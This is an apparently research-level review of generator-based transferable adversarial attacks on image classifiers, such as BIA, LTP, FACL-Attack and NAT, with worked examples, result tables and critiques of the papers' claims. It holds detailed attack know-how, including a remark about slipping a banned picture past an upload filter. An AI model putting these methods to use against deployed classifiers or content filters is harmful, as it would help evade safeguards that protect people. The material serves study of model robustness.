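A deep network computes its class scores layer by layer. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and later layers to combinations of these that help separate the classes. Each layer outputs feature maps, each a grid showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the third pooling layer of VGG-16 outputs 256 maps of 28 by 28 values.

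The 2019 attack, which Zhang and colleagues call CDA, trains its generator with a loss on the surrogate's class scores. They argued that this may tie the generator too closely to ImageNet, because the scores depend on ImageNet's classes, while the middle layers extract general features that other networks may share. BIA therefore ignores the scores and trains the generator to minimise

cos( f_L(x′), f_L(x) ), where cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

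Here x is the clean image, x′ is the altered one, and f_L is the surrogate's output at layer L, written as a single list of numbers.

Suppose the clean image gives the features (3, 4, 0). If the altered image gives (6, 8, 0), the cosine is still 1, because the feature vector has doubled in length without changing direction. If it gives (0, 4, 3), the cosine is 16/25 = 0.64, and if it gives (0, 0, 5), the cosine is 0. VGG-16's features at this layer are never negative, so the lowest possible cosine is 0, which the generator reaches only if the altered image activates none of the features that the clean image did.

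BIA takes its generator design and clipping step from CDA. For comparison, the team also trained CDA generators on ImageNet photographs, not chest X-rays, against the same ImageNet surrogates. Both attacks used one pass through the training data. The results therefore mainly show the effect of the different loss functions.

### Random normalization

Classifiers usually normalise an image first, subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. Brightness and contrast differ between datasets, and the standard deviation of ImageNet's pixel values is about twice that of SVHN, the house-number dataset. A generator trained only on ImageNet may learn perturbations that suit ImageNet's contrast. The first optional module tries to prevent this by changing both the clean and the altered image before they reach the surrogate:

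RN(x) = σ · (x − μ′) / σ′ + μ

Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in this formula. The constants μ and σ are ImageNet's usual mean and standard deviation, while μ′ and σ′ are random draws from normal distributions with means of 0.50 and 0.75, respectively, and a standard deviation of 0.08. When the surrogate subtracts μ and divides by σ, these constants cancel and leave (x − μ′)/σ′, so the module in effect replaces the surrogate's normalization with a random one.

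ImageNet's constants for red are μ = 0.485 and σ = 0.229, so for a red value of 0.60 the surrogate would normally receive (0.60 − 0.485)/0.229 ≈ 0.50. If the module draws μ′ = 0.50 and σ′ = 0.75, it changes 0.60 to about 0.516, and the surrogate receives 0.13. A perturbation of 10/255 then adds 0.05 to the surrogate's input instead of the usual 0.17.

With a typical draw of σ′, both the photograph and the perturbation reach the surrogate at less than a third of their usual contrast. Zhang and colleagues describe the module as simulating different data distributions, but nearly all draws lie between 0.51 and 0.99, a range that excludes ImageNet's own value and starts just above the 0.5 used by the team's classifiers for house numbers and other small images. The module may help mainly by training the generator on low-contrast images. In a test with VGG-16 as the surrogate, raising the mean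 of σ′ from 0.25 to 0.75, the largest value the team tried, lowered the accuracy of the bird, car and aircraft models by a further 3.16 points.

Ordinary data augmentation did not have the same benefit as random normalization. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, BIA alone left average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft at 58.71%. Adding random crops, flips and colour changes during training raised that accuracy to 62.29%, while random normalization lowered it to 47.78%.

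### Domain-agnostic attention

Some of an ImageNet model's feature maps respond to the main object even in a photograph from another dataset, while others respond mostly to the background. The second module gives more weight to positions where many maps respond. It averages the C maps of the clean image at each position,

A = | Σᵢ [f_L(x)]ᵢ | / C,

and multiplies every map by A before taking the cosine:

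cos( A ⊙ f_L(x′), A ⊙ f_L(x) ),

where ⊙ multiplies values at matching positions.

Suppose the layer has three maps and two positions, one on a car and one on the road behind it. The maps return (4, 3, 2) for the car and (0, 0, 3) for the road. The averages are 3 and 1, and multiplying each position's values by its average gives weighted features of (12, 9, 6) and (0, 0, 3).

| Change to the features | Cosine without attention | Cosine with attention |
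|---|---|---|
| The road's response of 3 disappears | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| The car's response of 3 disappears | 0.87 | 0.84 |

With the weights, disrupting the response to the car improves the generator's training objective far more than disrupting an equally strong response to the road, whereas both would improve it equally without the weights.

The name "domain-agnostic" comes from a comparison, shown for one photograph of a car, in which the averaged map of an ImageNet VGG-16 resembled that of a model trained to recognise cars. The paper also shows that both modules shift the generator's inner responses from the background towards the aircraft in one photograph of a Boeing 747. Accuracy on whole test sets is much better evidence of whether the modules help.

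### Seven datasets and thirteen target models

Zhang and colleagues call four of the seven target datasets coarse-grained and three fine-grained, depending on how similar the classes are.

| Dataset | Content | Type | Image size | Test images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | Coarse | 32 × 32 | 10,000 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday objects, plants, animals | Coarse | 32 × 32 | 10,000 | 100 |
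| STL-10 | Animals and vehicles | Coarse | 96 × 96 | 8,000 | 10 |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers | Coarse | 32 × 32 | 26,032 | 10 |
| CUB-200-2011 | Bird species | Fine | 448 × 448 | 5,740 | 200 |
| Stanford Cars | Car models | Fine | 448 × 448 | 8,041 | 196 |
| FGVC Aircraft | Aircraft types | Fine | 448 × 448 | 3,333 | 100 |

Most of these images show subjects that also appear in ImageNet, which has many classes of birds, dogs and vehicles. The target's label list is unfamiliar to the attacker in every case, but only the SVHN images clearly differ from ImageNet in subject.

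Each coarse-grained dataset has one target model, and all of these models come from *pytorch playground* (Chen, 2017), a public code collection for beginners. The accuracies it lists for them exactly match the clean accuracies in the BIA tables. In its code, the two CIFAR models are small VGG-style networks with seven convolutional layers. Their training script starts from random weights and uses only CIFAR images, so shared pretraining can't explain transfer to them, though it might explain transfer to the fine-grained targets.

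Each fine-grained dataset has three target models, built on ResNet-50, SENet154 and SE-ResNet101. The last two also learn how much weight to give each feature map. All nine models use DCL, a training method for telling very similar classes apart.

### Birds, cars and aircraft

The table gives accuracy after attack at ε = 10, averaged over the nine fine-grained targets. Their average clean accuracy is 90.85%.

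| Surrogate | CDA | BIA | BIA with random normalization | BIA with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.94% | 51.07% | 43.17% | 40.65% |
| VGG-19 | 63.64% | 58.71% | 47.78% | 42.68% |
| ResNet-152 | 57.36% | 47.08% | 38.67% | 41.60% |
| DenseNet-169 | 61.91% | 29.23% | 27.72% | 20.75% |

BIA beats CDA with every surrogate, by 5 to 33 points. The 29.23% and 20.75% in the last row come from by far the best of the four surrogates. The average accuracy across all four is 46.52% under BIA and 36.42% under BIA with attention.

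The DenseNet-169 results also give the best support for attacking features. Against seven ImageNet classifiers, including DenseNet-169 itself, CDA and BIA were almost equally strong, leaving average accuracy at 12.39% and 12.05%. Against classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, CDA left average accuracy at 61.91% and BIA at 29.23%. Both methods used the same generator design, training photographs and surrogate, so CDA's loss on class scores seems to produce perturbations that depend more on ImageNet than BIA's do.

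But attacking features was not enough by itself. SSP, an earlier attack that also disturbs features but optimises each image separately, did better than CDA when the surrogate was VGG-16 or DenseNet-169 and worse with the other two. Its best average result, 48.65% with DenseNet-169, was still far weaker than BIA's.

The target's architecture still mattered in the new domains. With DenseNet-169 and attention, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 classifiers fell to 12.36% on birds, 4.56% on cars and 3.90% on aircraft. The SENet154 and SE-ResNet101 classifiers kept between 13.59% and 40.85%. On cars, SENet154 was about nine times as accurate as ResNet-50 under attack, though their accuracy on clean images was almost the same.

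### CIFAR, STL-10 and house numbers

Results for the coarse-grained targets vary much more between datasets.

| Surrogate | Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean images | 93.78% | 74.27% | 77.59% | 96.03% |
| VGG-16 | CDA | 66.41% | 32.37% | 72.91% | 92.17% |
| VGG-16 | BIA | 57.38% | 22.47% | 69.45% | 90.44% |
| VGG-16 | BIA with random normalization | 52.81% | 20.82% | 67.55% | 88.03% |
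| VGG-19 | CDA | 81.60% | 51.53% | 71.43% | 92.64% |
| VGG-19 | BIA | 57.88% | 23.12% | 69.84% | 88.89% |
| VGG-19 | BIA with random normalization | 54.47% | 22.61% | 68.23% | 88.08% |
| ResNet-152 | CDA | 66.47% | 39.30% | 69.81% | 88.09% |
| ResNet-152 | BIA | 65.49% | 33.48% | 69.91% | 89.46% |
| ResNet-152 | BIA with random normalization | 61.23% | 32.84% | 68.04% | 85.79% |
| DenseNet-169 | CDA | 67.75% | 35.03% | 69.00% | 88.76% |
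| DenseNet-169 | BIA | 72.02% | 38.99% | 69.80% | 86.12% |
| DenseNet-169 | BIA with random normalization | 66.67% | 34.41% | 68.79% | 81.54% |

Plain BIA was weaker than CDA on three of the four datasets when DenseNet-169 was the surrogate, although Zhang and colleagues write that their methods consistently surpass earlier ones. Adding random normalization put BIA ahead of CDA, but only narrowly on the two CIFAR sets and STL-10.

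The abstract's average gain of 7.71 points over the best earlier method also depends heavily on VGG-19. CDA did unusually badly with that surrogate, leaving CIFAR-10 accuracy at 81.60%, compared with 66% to 68% for the other three surrogates. Without VGG-19, the average gain would be about 5 points.

DenseNet-169 was the best surrogate for birds, cars and aircraft but the worst for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the two VGG networks did best. The CIFAR targets are VGG-like, so part of the effect probably comes from the similar design of surrogate and target. An attacker who can't inspect the target may therefore find that a surrogate that worked well on one unknown model is a poor choice for the next.

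Dividing the targets into "coarse" and "fine" also obscures a strong result on a coarse dataset. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, BIA lowered accuracy by 52 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 40 points on the fine-grained targets. Accuracy fell by 36 points on CIFAR-10, but by only 8 on STL-10 and 6 on SVHN.

### The missing noise baseline

The paper's tables don't include results for random noise. This matters little for the fine-grained targets, because noise at ε = 10 is very unlikely to lower a good classifier's accuracy by 60 points, but it matters a great deal for STL-10 and SVHN. Naseer and colleagues found that VGG-19 classified 64.65% of ImageNet photographs correctly under noise with this budget, and the BIA paper gives its clean accuracy as 70.95%. If both teams used the same weights, noise lowered VGG-19's accuracy by about 6 points, which is close to the drop that BIA with a VGG-16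 surrogate caused in the STL-10 and SVHN models.

Other models may tolerate noise better or worse, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. The paper's results for PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps on each image, give another rough estimate. PGD lowered STL-10 accuracy by about 3 points whichever surrogate produced the perturbation, and SVHN accuracy by 1 to 2 points. If PGD transfers so badly here that it acts like noise, BIA with VGG-16 lowers accuracy by about 5 points more than noise does on STL-10 and about 4 points more on SVHN.

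Even those points may not come from anything the surrogate learned. Plain BIA left STL-10 accuracy between 69.45% and 69.91% with all four surrogates, although CIFAR-10 accuracy varied by almost 15 points across the same generators. Perhaps every BIA generator adds a texture that disturbs the STL-10 model more than pixel noise does, whatever features the generator was trained to disrupt. The shuffled-perturbation control of Xie and colleagues would help test this explanation.

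CDA's results are consistent with this. Smoothing the generator's output with a 3 × 3 filter removed most of CDA's effect on CIFAR-10, which suggests the attack relied on fine detail there. On SVHN, smoothing changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points and made the attack slightly stronger with three of the four surrogates.

The DenseNet-169 generator with random normalization provides the strongest evidence of real transfer to SVHN. It lowered accuracy by 14 points, compared with 8 when VGG-16 was the surrogate, and the effect of noise would not depend on the surrogate in this way. But the classifier still labeled more than four fifths of the house numbers correctly.

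### Normalization, resolution and the number of classes

Zhang and colleagues found that random normalization helped more than attention on the coarse-grained datasets but less on the fine-grained ones. They suggested two reasons, which may also help explain why the two groups respond so differently to the attack.

The first is input normalization. The coarse-grained targets subtract 0.5 and divide by 0.5, while the fine-grained targets use the same constants as the ImageNet surrogates. Random normalization might help by compensating for this difference.

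However, the choice of constants makes little difference to what a trained network can compute. For the red channel, applying a first-layer weight w to (x − 0.5)/0.5 has the same effect as applying 0.458w to (x − 0.485)/0.229, apart from a constant that the layer's bias can absorb. Two networks can therefore normalise an image differently and still respond identically to it, except near padded edges. The results don't fit the explanation well either. Averaged over the four surrogates, random normalization lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on the coarse-grained targets and by 7.2 points on the fine-grained ones, which used the same constants as the surrogates.

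The second reason, resolution, is more plausible. The generator learns from images 224 pixels wide, where a 10-pixel-wide texture patch covers 4% of the width. The same patch covers 2% of the width of a bird photograph and almost a third of the width of a CIFAR image. The surrogate's middle-layer features are also much coarser for small images, so disrupting them may have less effect on the features that the target uses.

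Resolution still can't explain the order of the results. STL-10 images are three times as wide as CIFAR images, yet the STL-10 model lost far less accuracy. CIFAR-100 and SVHN images are the same size, but with VGG-16 as the surrogate, one target lost 52 points of accuracy and the other lost 6.

The results on the two CIFAR targets suggest that the number of classes matters. The models have the same design and image size, and their training code differs only in the dataset. BIA lowered accuracy by 52 points on CIFAR-100 and by 36 on CIFAR-10. A model with 100 classes has more similar alternatives to confuse than one with 10. The CIFAR-100 model was also less accurate to begin with, so more of its correct answers were probably close calls. SVHN's resistance could be due to its having only ten classes or to its subject, which is the least like ImageNet's photographs.

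### Which layer to attack

The team trained generators against layers at several depths in each surrogate. Shallow and middle layers generally gave better transfer to other domains, while deep layers gave better transfer to other ImageNet models. In ResNet-152, whose convolutional blocks run from stage 2 to stage 5, a stage-2 block worked best against the coarse-grained targets and a stage-3 block against the fine-grained targets. A stage-5 block was more effective against ImageNet classifiers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that low-level features are more similar across domains and high-level features are more specific to a single domain.

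This agrees with the comparison between CDA and BIA, since class scores lie deeper than any feature layer. It also means that someone who tuned the attack using only ImageNet classifiers would choose a layer too deep for other domains. *NAT* (2025), which describes a later attack on individual neurons, points out that BIA needs held-out models to choose its layer at least once. BIA's tests of layer depth and random normalization settings used the same groups of datasets as its main results. The attacker in these experiments therefore benefits from some information about how other domains respond, even though the generator never trains on their images. A real attacker can now start from the published finding, but how well the chosen layers work on entirely new domains is less certain than the tables suggest.

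*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) trained generators against surrogate vision transformers that had learned from unlabeled images. Transfer tended to increase with layer depth up to the tenth layer, then dropped at the eleventh. This matches BIA's results within ImageNet, but the depth test used ImageNet classifiers as targets, so it doesn't show whether shallower layers would work better on other domains.

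### Ensembles, random seeds and both modules together

An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate will work best can train one generator against several. The paper compares VGG-16 alone with an ensemble of all four surrogates, and the ensemble looks much stronger against the SENet154 targets. With plain BIA, switching from VGG-16 to the ensemble lowered their accuracy from 52.99% to 29.15% on birds, from 69.90% to 46.47% on cars and from 60.31% to 36.87% on aircraft. The gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 were at most 2.4 points.

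VGG-16 is a weak baseline for this comparison because the ensemble includes DenseNet-169. Against the same three targets, DenseNet-169 alone left accuracies of 29.29% on birds, 44.46% on cars and 27.84% on aircraft, matching the ensemble on birds and beating it on the other two. On SVHN with random normalization, the ensemble reached 81.66% and DenseNet-169 alone 81.54%. An ensemble does protect the attacker from relying on one poor surrogate. With attention, it also beat each surrogate used alone on the SENet154 model of birds, leaving 18.47%, compared with 29.31% for DenseNet-169.

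To check how much the results depend on chance, the team trained each version of the VGG-16 generator five more times with different random seeds. For plain BIA, the standard deviation was at most 0.31 points on the coarse-grained datasets, but reached 1.86 points on the SENet154 aircraft classifier. Most of the differences between BIA and its variants are much larger than these deviations. Attention had no clear effect on STL-10, where accuracy averaged 69.91% with it and 69.76% without it. On SVHN it weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 90.25% to 91.86%. The repeated runs covered only VGG-16, so the DenseNet-169 results lack a similar check.

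Using both modules together helped in some cases. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the five runs gave these averages for accuracy after attack, with the fine-grained figures again for SENet154:

| Target | BIA | With random normalization | With attention | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.16% | 52.70% | 54.90% | 50.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.39% | 21.46% | 21.44% | 20.24% |
| STL-10 | 69.76% | 67.10% | 69.91% | 67.38% |
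| SVHN | 90.25% | 88.26% | 91.86% | 90.85% |
| Birds | 52.55% | 47.30% | 41.10% | 41.13% |
| Cars | 69.55% | 63.58% | 58.41% | 56.93% |
| Aircraft | 59.68% | 53.66% | 48.67% | 36.92% |

Combining the two modules improved on the better single module by almost 12 points on aircraft but not at all on birds, and on SVHN the combination was weaker than random normalization alone.

Combining the modules was less effective with DenseNet-169. Zhang and colleagues found in averaged feature maps that random normalization strengthened VGG-16's response to the main object but suppressed DenseNet-169's. They speculate that this explains the weaker result, because attention has less of the object to focus on. Their explanation fits the low contrast that random normalization produces, since two networks can easily differ in how well they handle faint images.

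### Starting from birds

All the results so far come from generators trained on ImageNet, the largest and most varied dataset in the paper. To test a narrower source, the team trained generators on 5,794 bird photographs from the CUB-200-2011 test set. The surrogate was a DCL classifier of bird species built on ResNet-50. The table compares the results with those for ResNet-152, the ImageNet surrogate closest in design to the bird classifier. Figures for cars and aircraft are averages over the SENet154 and SE-ResNet101 targets.

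| Target dataset | Clean | CDA from birds | BIA from birds | BIA from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.78% | 83.61% | 82.62% | 65.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.27% | 54.83% | 54.57% | 33.48% |
| STL-10 | 77.59% | 70.49% | 71.43% | 69.91% |
| SVHN | 96.03% | 91.81% | 91.67% | 89.46% |
| Stanford Cars | 93.17% | 74.37% | 68.25% | 60.67% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 91.99% | 71.17% | 57.90% | 41.83% |

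BIA was clearly better than CDA on cars and aircraft, but the two methods were within a point of each other on the coarse-grained datasets. The bird generator also lowered the average accuracy of the seven ImageNet classifiers from 74.17% to 44.15%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results on CIFAR to the small training set, and conclude that an attacker needs a large dataset such as ImageNet. The number of training steps may be just as important. They report training every generator for one pass, with 16 images at a time. If that includes the bird generator, it had about 360 updates, compared with 75,000 for an ImageNet generator. But too little training can't be the whole explanation, since the bird generator still lowered accuracy by 34 points on the aircraft models and 30 on the ImageNet classifiers.

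The distance between domains could also explain the pattern. A network that has learned to separate 200 species of bird in large, detailed photographs may share few features with one that sorts tiny pictures into ships, frogs and trucks. SVHN fits this explanation less well. With the attention module, the bird generator left SVHN accuracy at 87.28%, lower than any of the four ImageNet generators did. Training on a large collection of everyday photographs therefore doesn't seem to make the attack on the house-number model stronger.

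The surrogates also differ in architecture. Among ImageNet surrogates, moving from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after attack from 57.38% to 65.49%, so a ResNet-50 surrogate would probably have produced a weaker attack than VGG-16 whatever its training data. Subtracting that 8-point difference leaves about 17 of the 25 points between VGG-16 and the bird surrogate for the other explanations. The paper doesn't test how much of the remainder comes from the size of the training set, which would require training a generator on 5,794 ImageNet photographs against an ImageNet ResNet-50 for the same number of steps.

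## Later generators tested on the same datasets

Most generator attacks that followed CDA and BIA keep BIA's set-up, training the generator on ImageNet and testing it on classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. They differ mainly in the loss used to train the generator. In a 2025 comparison with VGG-16 as the surrogate and ε = 10, BIA reduced the classifiers' average accuracy to 50.93%, and the strongest newer attack reduced it to 40.94%. BIA had already reduced it to 29.23% with a DenseNet-169 surrogate, so a better surrogate helped the attacker more than the newer training methods did.

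Several of the newer attacks were also tested on easier datasets. FACL-Attack, NAT and AIM have cross-domain results only for fine-grained datasets, where BIA worked well, and none for CIFAR, STL-10 or the house-number dataset. dSVA has results for all seven.

### Distance between features

Krishna Kanth Nakka and Mathieu Salzmann published LTP ("Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations") in 2021, shortly before BIA. Like BIA, LTP attacks the surrogate's intermediate features. It trains its generator to maximise the squared distance between the clean and altered features,

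‖f_L(x′) − f_L(x)‖²,

while BIA minimises their cosine. Suppose the clean image gives the features (3, 4, 0).

| Altered features | What changed | Cosine | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8, 0) | Every response doubled | 1.00 | 25 |
| (0, 4, 0) | One response disappeared | 0.80 | 9 |
| (3, 4, 12) | A strong new response appeared | 0.38 | 144 |

Both losses favour the last row, where the original responses are intact but a much larger new one is added. LTP favours it more strongly, because squaring makes one large change count more than many small ones.

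*NAT*, which Nakka wrote with Alexandre Alahi, provides evidence that LTP's generator does something similar. They examined a VGG-16 layer with 512 feature maps, which they call neurons. LTP strongly changed one neuron, moderately changed a handful, and left about 424 largely unaffected. The eight most affected neurons all responded to similar circular textures, and the same texture was visible in the altered image. If this is typical, LTP's success depends on whether the target model also responds to that texture.

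Nakka and Alahi also trained a generator against a single neuron, number 241, whose pattern closely resembles those of LTP and BIA. The generator fooled an ImageNet ResNet-152 on 66.7% of images and DenseNet-121 on 85.7%, compared with 68.5% and 84.6% for LTP. It was weaker on RegNet, another convolutional network, where it fooled the model on 72.7% of images, compared with 82.1% for LTP. Attacking one neuron out of 512 can therefore work nearly as well as attacking all of them.

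### Frequency bands

Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) based *FACL-Attack* on the idea that some parts of an image vary more between domains than others. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad areas of colour and brightness, and high frequencies describe the finest detail. Earlier research on making classifiers work in new domains had treated both as specific to a domain, and the middle frequencies as carrying content that domains share, such as shape. FACL-Attack uses this division twice during training, which adds no time to producing an adversarial image afterwards.

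The first use is to vary the generator's input. A discrete cosine transform converts each colour channel into coefficients, one for each wave pattern. The attack multiplies each low-frequency and high-frequency coefficient by a random number between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ, leaves the mid-frequency ones unchanged, and reverses the transform. With ρ = 0.5, a coefficient of 100 can become anything from 50 to 150. Training on such varied colours and fine detail should make the generator rely on them less.

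The formula adds Gaussian noise to the whole image before the transform, and this noise spreads evenly over all frequencies. The middle band therefore changes, though only by the noise, whereas according to the paper only the low and high frequencies change.

The second use is in the loss. The attack filters the clean and altered images into a middle-band version (m) and a version with only low and high frequencies (lh), and passes all four through the surrogate. It then minimises

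cos( f_L(x′_m), f_L(x_m) ) − cos( f_L(x′_lh), f_L(x_lh) )

together with BIA's loss on the unfiltered images. A perturbation that lowers both cosines from 1 to 0.4 gains nothing from this formula, because the two terms cancel. One that lowers the first to 0.4 and the second only to 0.9 brings the value down to −0.5. The generator therefore does best by disrupting what the surrogate extracts from the middle frequencies and leaving the rest alone.

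Yang and colleagues show example images in which the new loss concentrates the changes on object shapes. The comparison in *NAT* provides stronger evidence, as FACL-Attack left an average accuracy of 44.05%, about 7 points lower than BIA did. That gain combines the effects of the varied input and the new loss, so it doesn't show that the choice of band matters. A generator trained with the bands reversed would be a useful control, since random variation and an extra loss term might help whichever bands they are applied to.

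### Class names as a guide

Yang, Jeong and Yoon then added CLIP in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024). OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The model turns images and text into vectors in a shared space, where a photograph of a dog lies close to the words describing it. A sketch of a dog should also lie near those words, so the researchers reasoned that moving an image away from its class name in this space would disrupt content that survives a change of domain.

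CLIP correctly classified 60.2% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes, without training on the task. A ResNet-101 trained on labelled ImageNet photographs classified 25.2% correctly. The two models were about equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Their method, PDCL-Attack, first learns a prompt. Instead of writing a phrase such as "a photo of a" before each class name, it optimises several vectors of 512 numbers that take the phrase's place, using a few labelled ImageNet images per class. CLIP itself stays frozen. The attack then trains the generator with BIA's cosine loss on the surrogate plus a second loss on CLIP's vectors:

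‖φ′ − τ′‖² + max( 0, α − ‖φ′ − τ‖ )²

Here φ′, τ and τ′ are CLIP's vectors for the altered image, the correct class name and a wrong class name, respectively. To choose the wrong class, the attack draws 16 random candidates and takes the one least similar to the clean image. The first term pulls the altered image towards the wrong name, and the second pushes it away from the correct name until the distance reaches α. If α were 1, an image at distance 0.6 from the correct name would have a penalty of 0.16, and an image beyond 1 would have none.

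Yang and colleagues compare PDCL-Attack with GAMA, an earlier generator attack that also uses CLIP. Their new loss improved on GAMA by 1.87 percentage points, and adding the learned prompt raised the improvement to 4.65, so the prompt contributed more than the loss. Because both attacks use CLIP, these figures don't measure how much CLIP helps.

CLIP also weakens the assumption that the attacker knows nothing about the target domain. Its training set of 400 million captioned images very likely contains many birds, cars and aircraft, often named in the captions. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* excludes PDCL-Attack from its comparisons because such attacks use outside knowledge from models trained on web-scale data.

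### One generator for each neuron

If LTP and BIA mostly disturb one kind of texture, an attacker might do better by choosing the texture deliberately. NAT trains a separate generator for each neuron j, with LTP's loss restricted to that neuron:

‖f_Lʲ(x′) − f_Lʲ(x)‖²

Nakka and Alahi expected a generator trained to disturb one neuron to learn a stronger pattern than a generator trained to disturb 512 neurons at once. They also expected simple visual patterns to be common to many networks.

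Training 512 generators in full would take a lot of computation, so each one was first trained on about 3% of ImageNet, which took 15 minutes per generator. The generators were then ranked by how well they fooled DenseNet-121, a separate ImageNet classifier, and the best 40 were retrained on the full dataset. An attacker with only one attempt per image uses the top-ranked generator, which targets neuron 250.

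That generator fooled 16 convolutional ImageNet classifiers on an average of 84.0% of images, compared with 71.5% for LTP. On seven vision transformers it averaged 25.0%, compared with 18.9% for BIA, the best older attack on those models. Much of the advantage seems to come from the choice of neuron. The generator for neuron 250 fooled ResNet-152 on 89.1% of images and the generator for neuron 241 on only 66.7%, although both attacked a single neuron with the same loss.

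The ranking uses a second ImageNet model, which gives the attacker more help than a single surrogate would. BIA and LTP also needed such a model to choose a layer, but there were far fewer options. The second model doesn't seem essential, because when Nakka and Alahi ranked the generators on the surrogate itself, VGG-16, the top one still beat the older attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The ranking is also imperfect because it relies on short training runs. The generator for neuron 391 ranked sixth but turned out to be more than 4 points stronger than the one ranked first.

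### A common comparison

*NAT* compares six attacks on the nine fine-grained classifiers used to test BIA. All six attacks use VGG-16 as the surrogate and ε = 10. The table shows accuracy after attack, and each of its three middle columns is an average over the bird, car and aircraft classifiers that share an architecture. GAP is a 2018 generator attack that uses ordinary cross-entropy.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | SENet154 | SE-ResNet101 | All nine |
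|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.24% | 90.74% | 90.45% | 90.81% |
| GAP | 70.44% | 68.29% | 70.61% | 69.78% |
| CDA | 71.94% | 64.10% | 75.96% | 70.67% |
| BIA | 33.65% | 61.08% | 58.07% | 50.93% |
| LTP | 24.10% | 59.94% | 66.14% | 50.06% |
| FACL-Attack | 23.68% | 53.93% | 54.55% | 44.05% |
| NAT, one attempt | 30.23% | 40.72% | 51.88% | 40.94% |

The largest improvement comes from training generators on intermediate features instead of class scores. GAP and CDA, which use class scores, trail the rest by about 20 points or more. CDA's relativistic loss did not help here, since GAP was slightly stronger without it. However, the two generators may differ in other ways, because Nakka and Alahi trained the GAP generator themselves and used a published one for CDA.

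LTP and BIA perform almost equally well on average, but LTP was about 10 points stronger on the ResNet-50 classifiers and 8 points weaker on the SE-ResNet101 ones. NAT leads FACL-Attack by 3.1 points, although the paper's text gives the lead as 3.5. Most of that lead comes from SENet154, where NAT was 13 points stronger, but on ResNet-50 it was more than 6 points weaker. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture therefore has only a modest reason to prefer NAT for a single attempt.

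The averages by architecture are safer to use than FACL-Attack's separate results for cars and aircraft. BIA, LTP and NAT did better on aircraft than on cars, but the comparison shows FACL-Attack doing much worse on aircraft. Yang and colleagues list cars before aircraft, while Nakka and Alahi list aircraft first, so someone may have copied the results into the wrong columns. That mistake would not change any figure in the table above.

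### Several attempts at each image

Nakka and Alahi also let the attacker try more than one generator on each image. They count an image as correctly classified only if the target gets every altered version right. Average accuracy fell from 40.94% with one attempt to 17.97% with 10 and 12.38% with 40.

Suppose two generators are tested on four images. The first fools the target on images 1 and 2, and the second on images 2 and 3. Each alone leaves an accuracy of 50%. The target classifies only image 4 correctly against both, so accuracy over two attempts is 25%, even though neither generator has become stronger.

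If the 10 attempts were independent and each left 41% of images correctly classified, only about 0.01% of images would be classified correctly every time. The actual figure is 18%, so the attempts tend to fail on the same images. The SE-ResNet101 classifiers were the most robust, with an average accuracy of 32.61% after 10 attempts, compared with 6.71% for the ResNet-50 classifiers.

Trying several versions relaxes the assumption that the attacker can't query the target. The attacker must submit up to 10 images and, in most uses, check the target's answers to learn which one worked. This still requires much less access than attacks that use those answers to adjust the perturbation, because NAT fixes its generators and their order in advance. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter may not need to see any labels, since one accepted upload is enough, but the filter's operator could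 notice 10 nearly identical uploads. If the attacker has only one chance, the relevant figure is 40.94%.

The older attacks get only one attempt in this comparison. An attacker could also train several BIA generators, each against a different surrogate or layer, and try them in turn. The comparison doesn't test this, so it's unclear how much of the drop from 41% to 18% depends on NAT's choice of neurons and how much any varied set of perturbations would achieve.

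In a further experiment with 40 attempts, Nakka and Alahi varied the model used to rank the neurons. Average accuracy was 13.6% with DenseNet-121, 14.6% with VGG-16 and 9.5% with ResNet-152. The DenseNet-121 figure differs from the 12.38% above, although the set-up appears to be the same. Nearly all of ResNet-152's advantage came from one dataset, where accuracy was 6.26% instead of 18.5%. Nakka and Alahi caution that all nine targets derive from ResNets, which may favour neurons chosen with a ResNet.

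### Self-supervised transformers as surrogates

dSVA changes the surrogate as well as the loss. An ordinary classifier learns to reduce each training image to one of ImageNet's labels. A self-supervised model learns from the images alone, so its features may preserve more of their content and depend less on ImageNet's classes. dSVA attacks two such vision transformers, both trained on ImageNet. DINO learned to give matching outputs for different views of the same image, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches. The method's developers expected DINO to capture overall shape and MAE to capture local texture, so that disturbing both would affect a wider range of target models.

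At every layer, a vision transformer computes a query, a key and a value for each patch of an image. It compares a patch's query with the other patches' keys to determine how heavily to weight each of their values, then combines the values. dSVA trains its generator to reduce the cosine between the clean and altered images' keys in DINO and between their queries in MAE, weighting the two models equally. It can also give more weight to patches that receive more attention. These patch weights include a constant factor of 100, which should have no effect because it cancels out in a cosine.

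The ablations, all on ImageNet classifiers, support combining DINO and MAE. Averaged over 12 targets, the fooling rate was 79.5% with both models, 65.1% with DINO alone and 66.4% with MAE alone. Attacking a layer's complete output worked less well than attacking keys or queries, and a transformer trained with labels was a worse surrogate than either self-supervised model.

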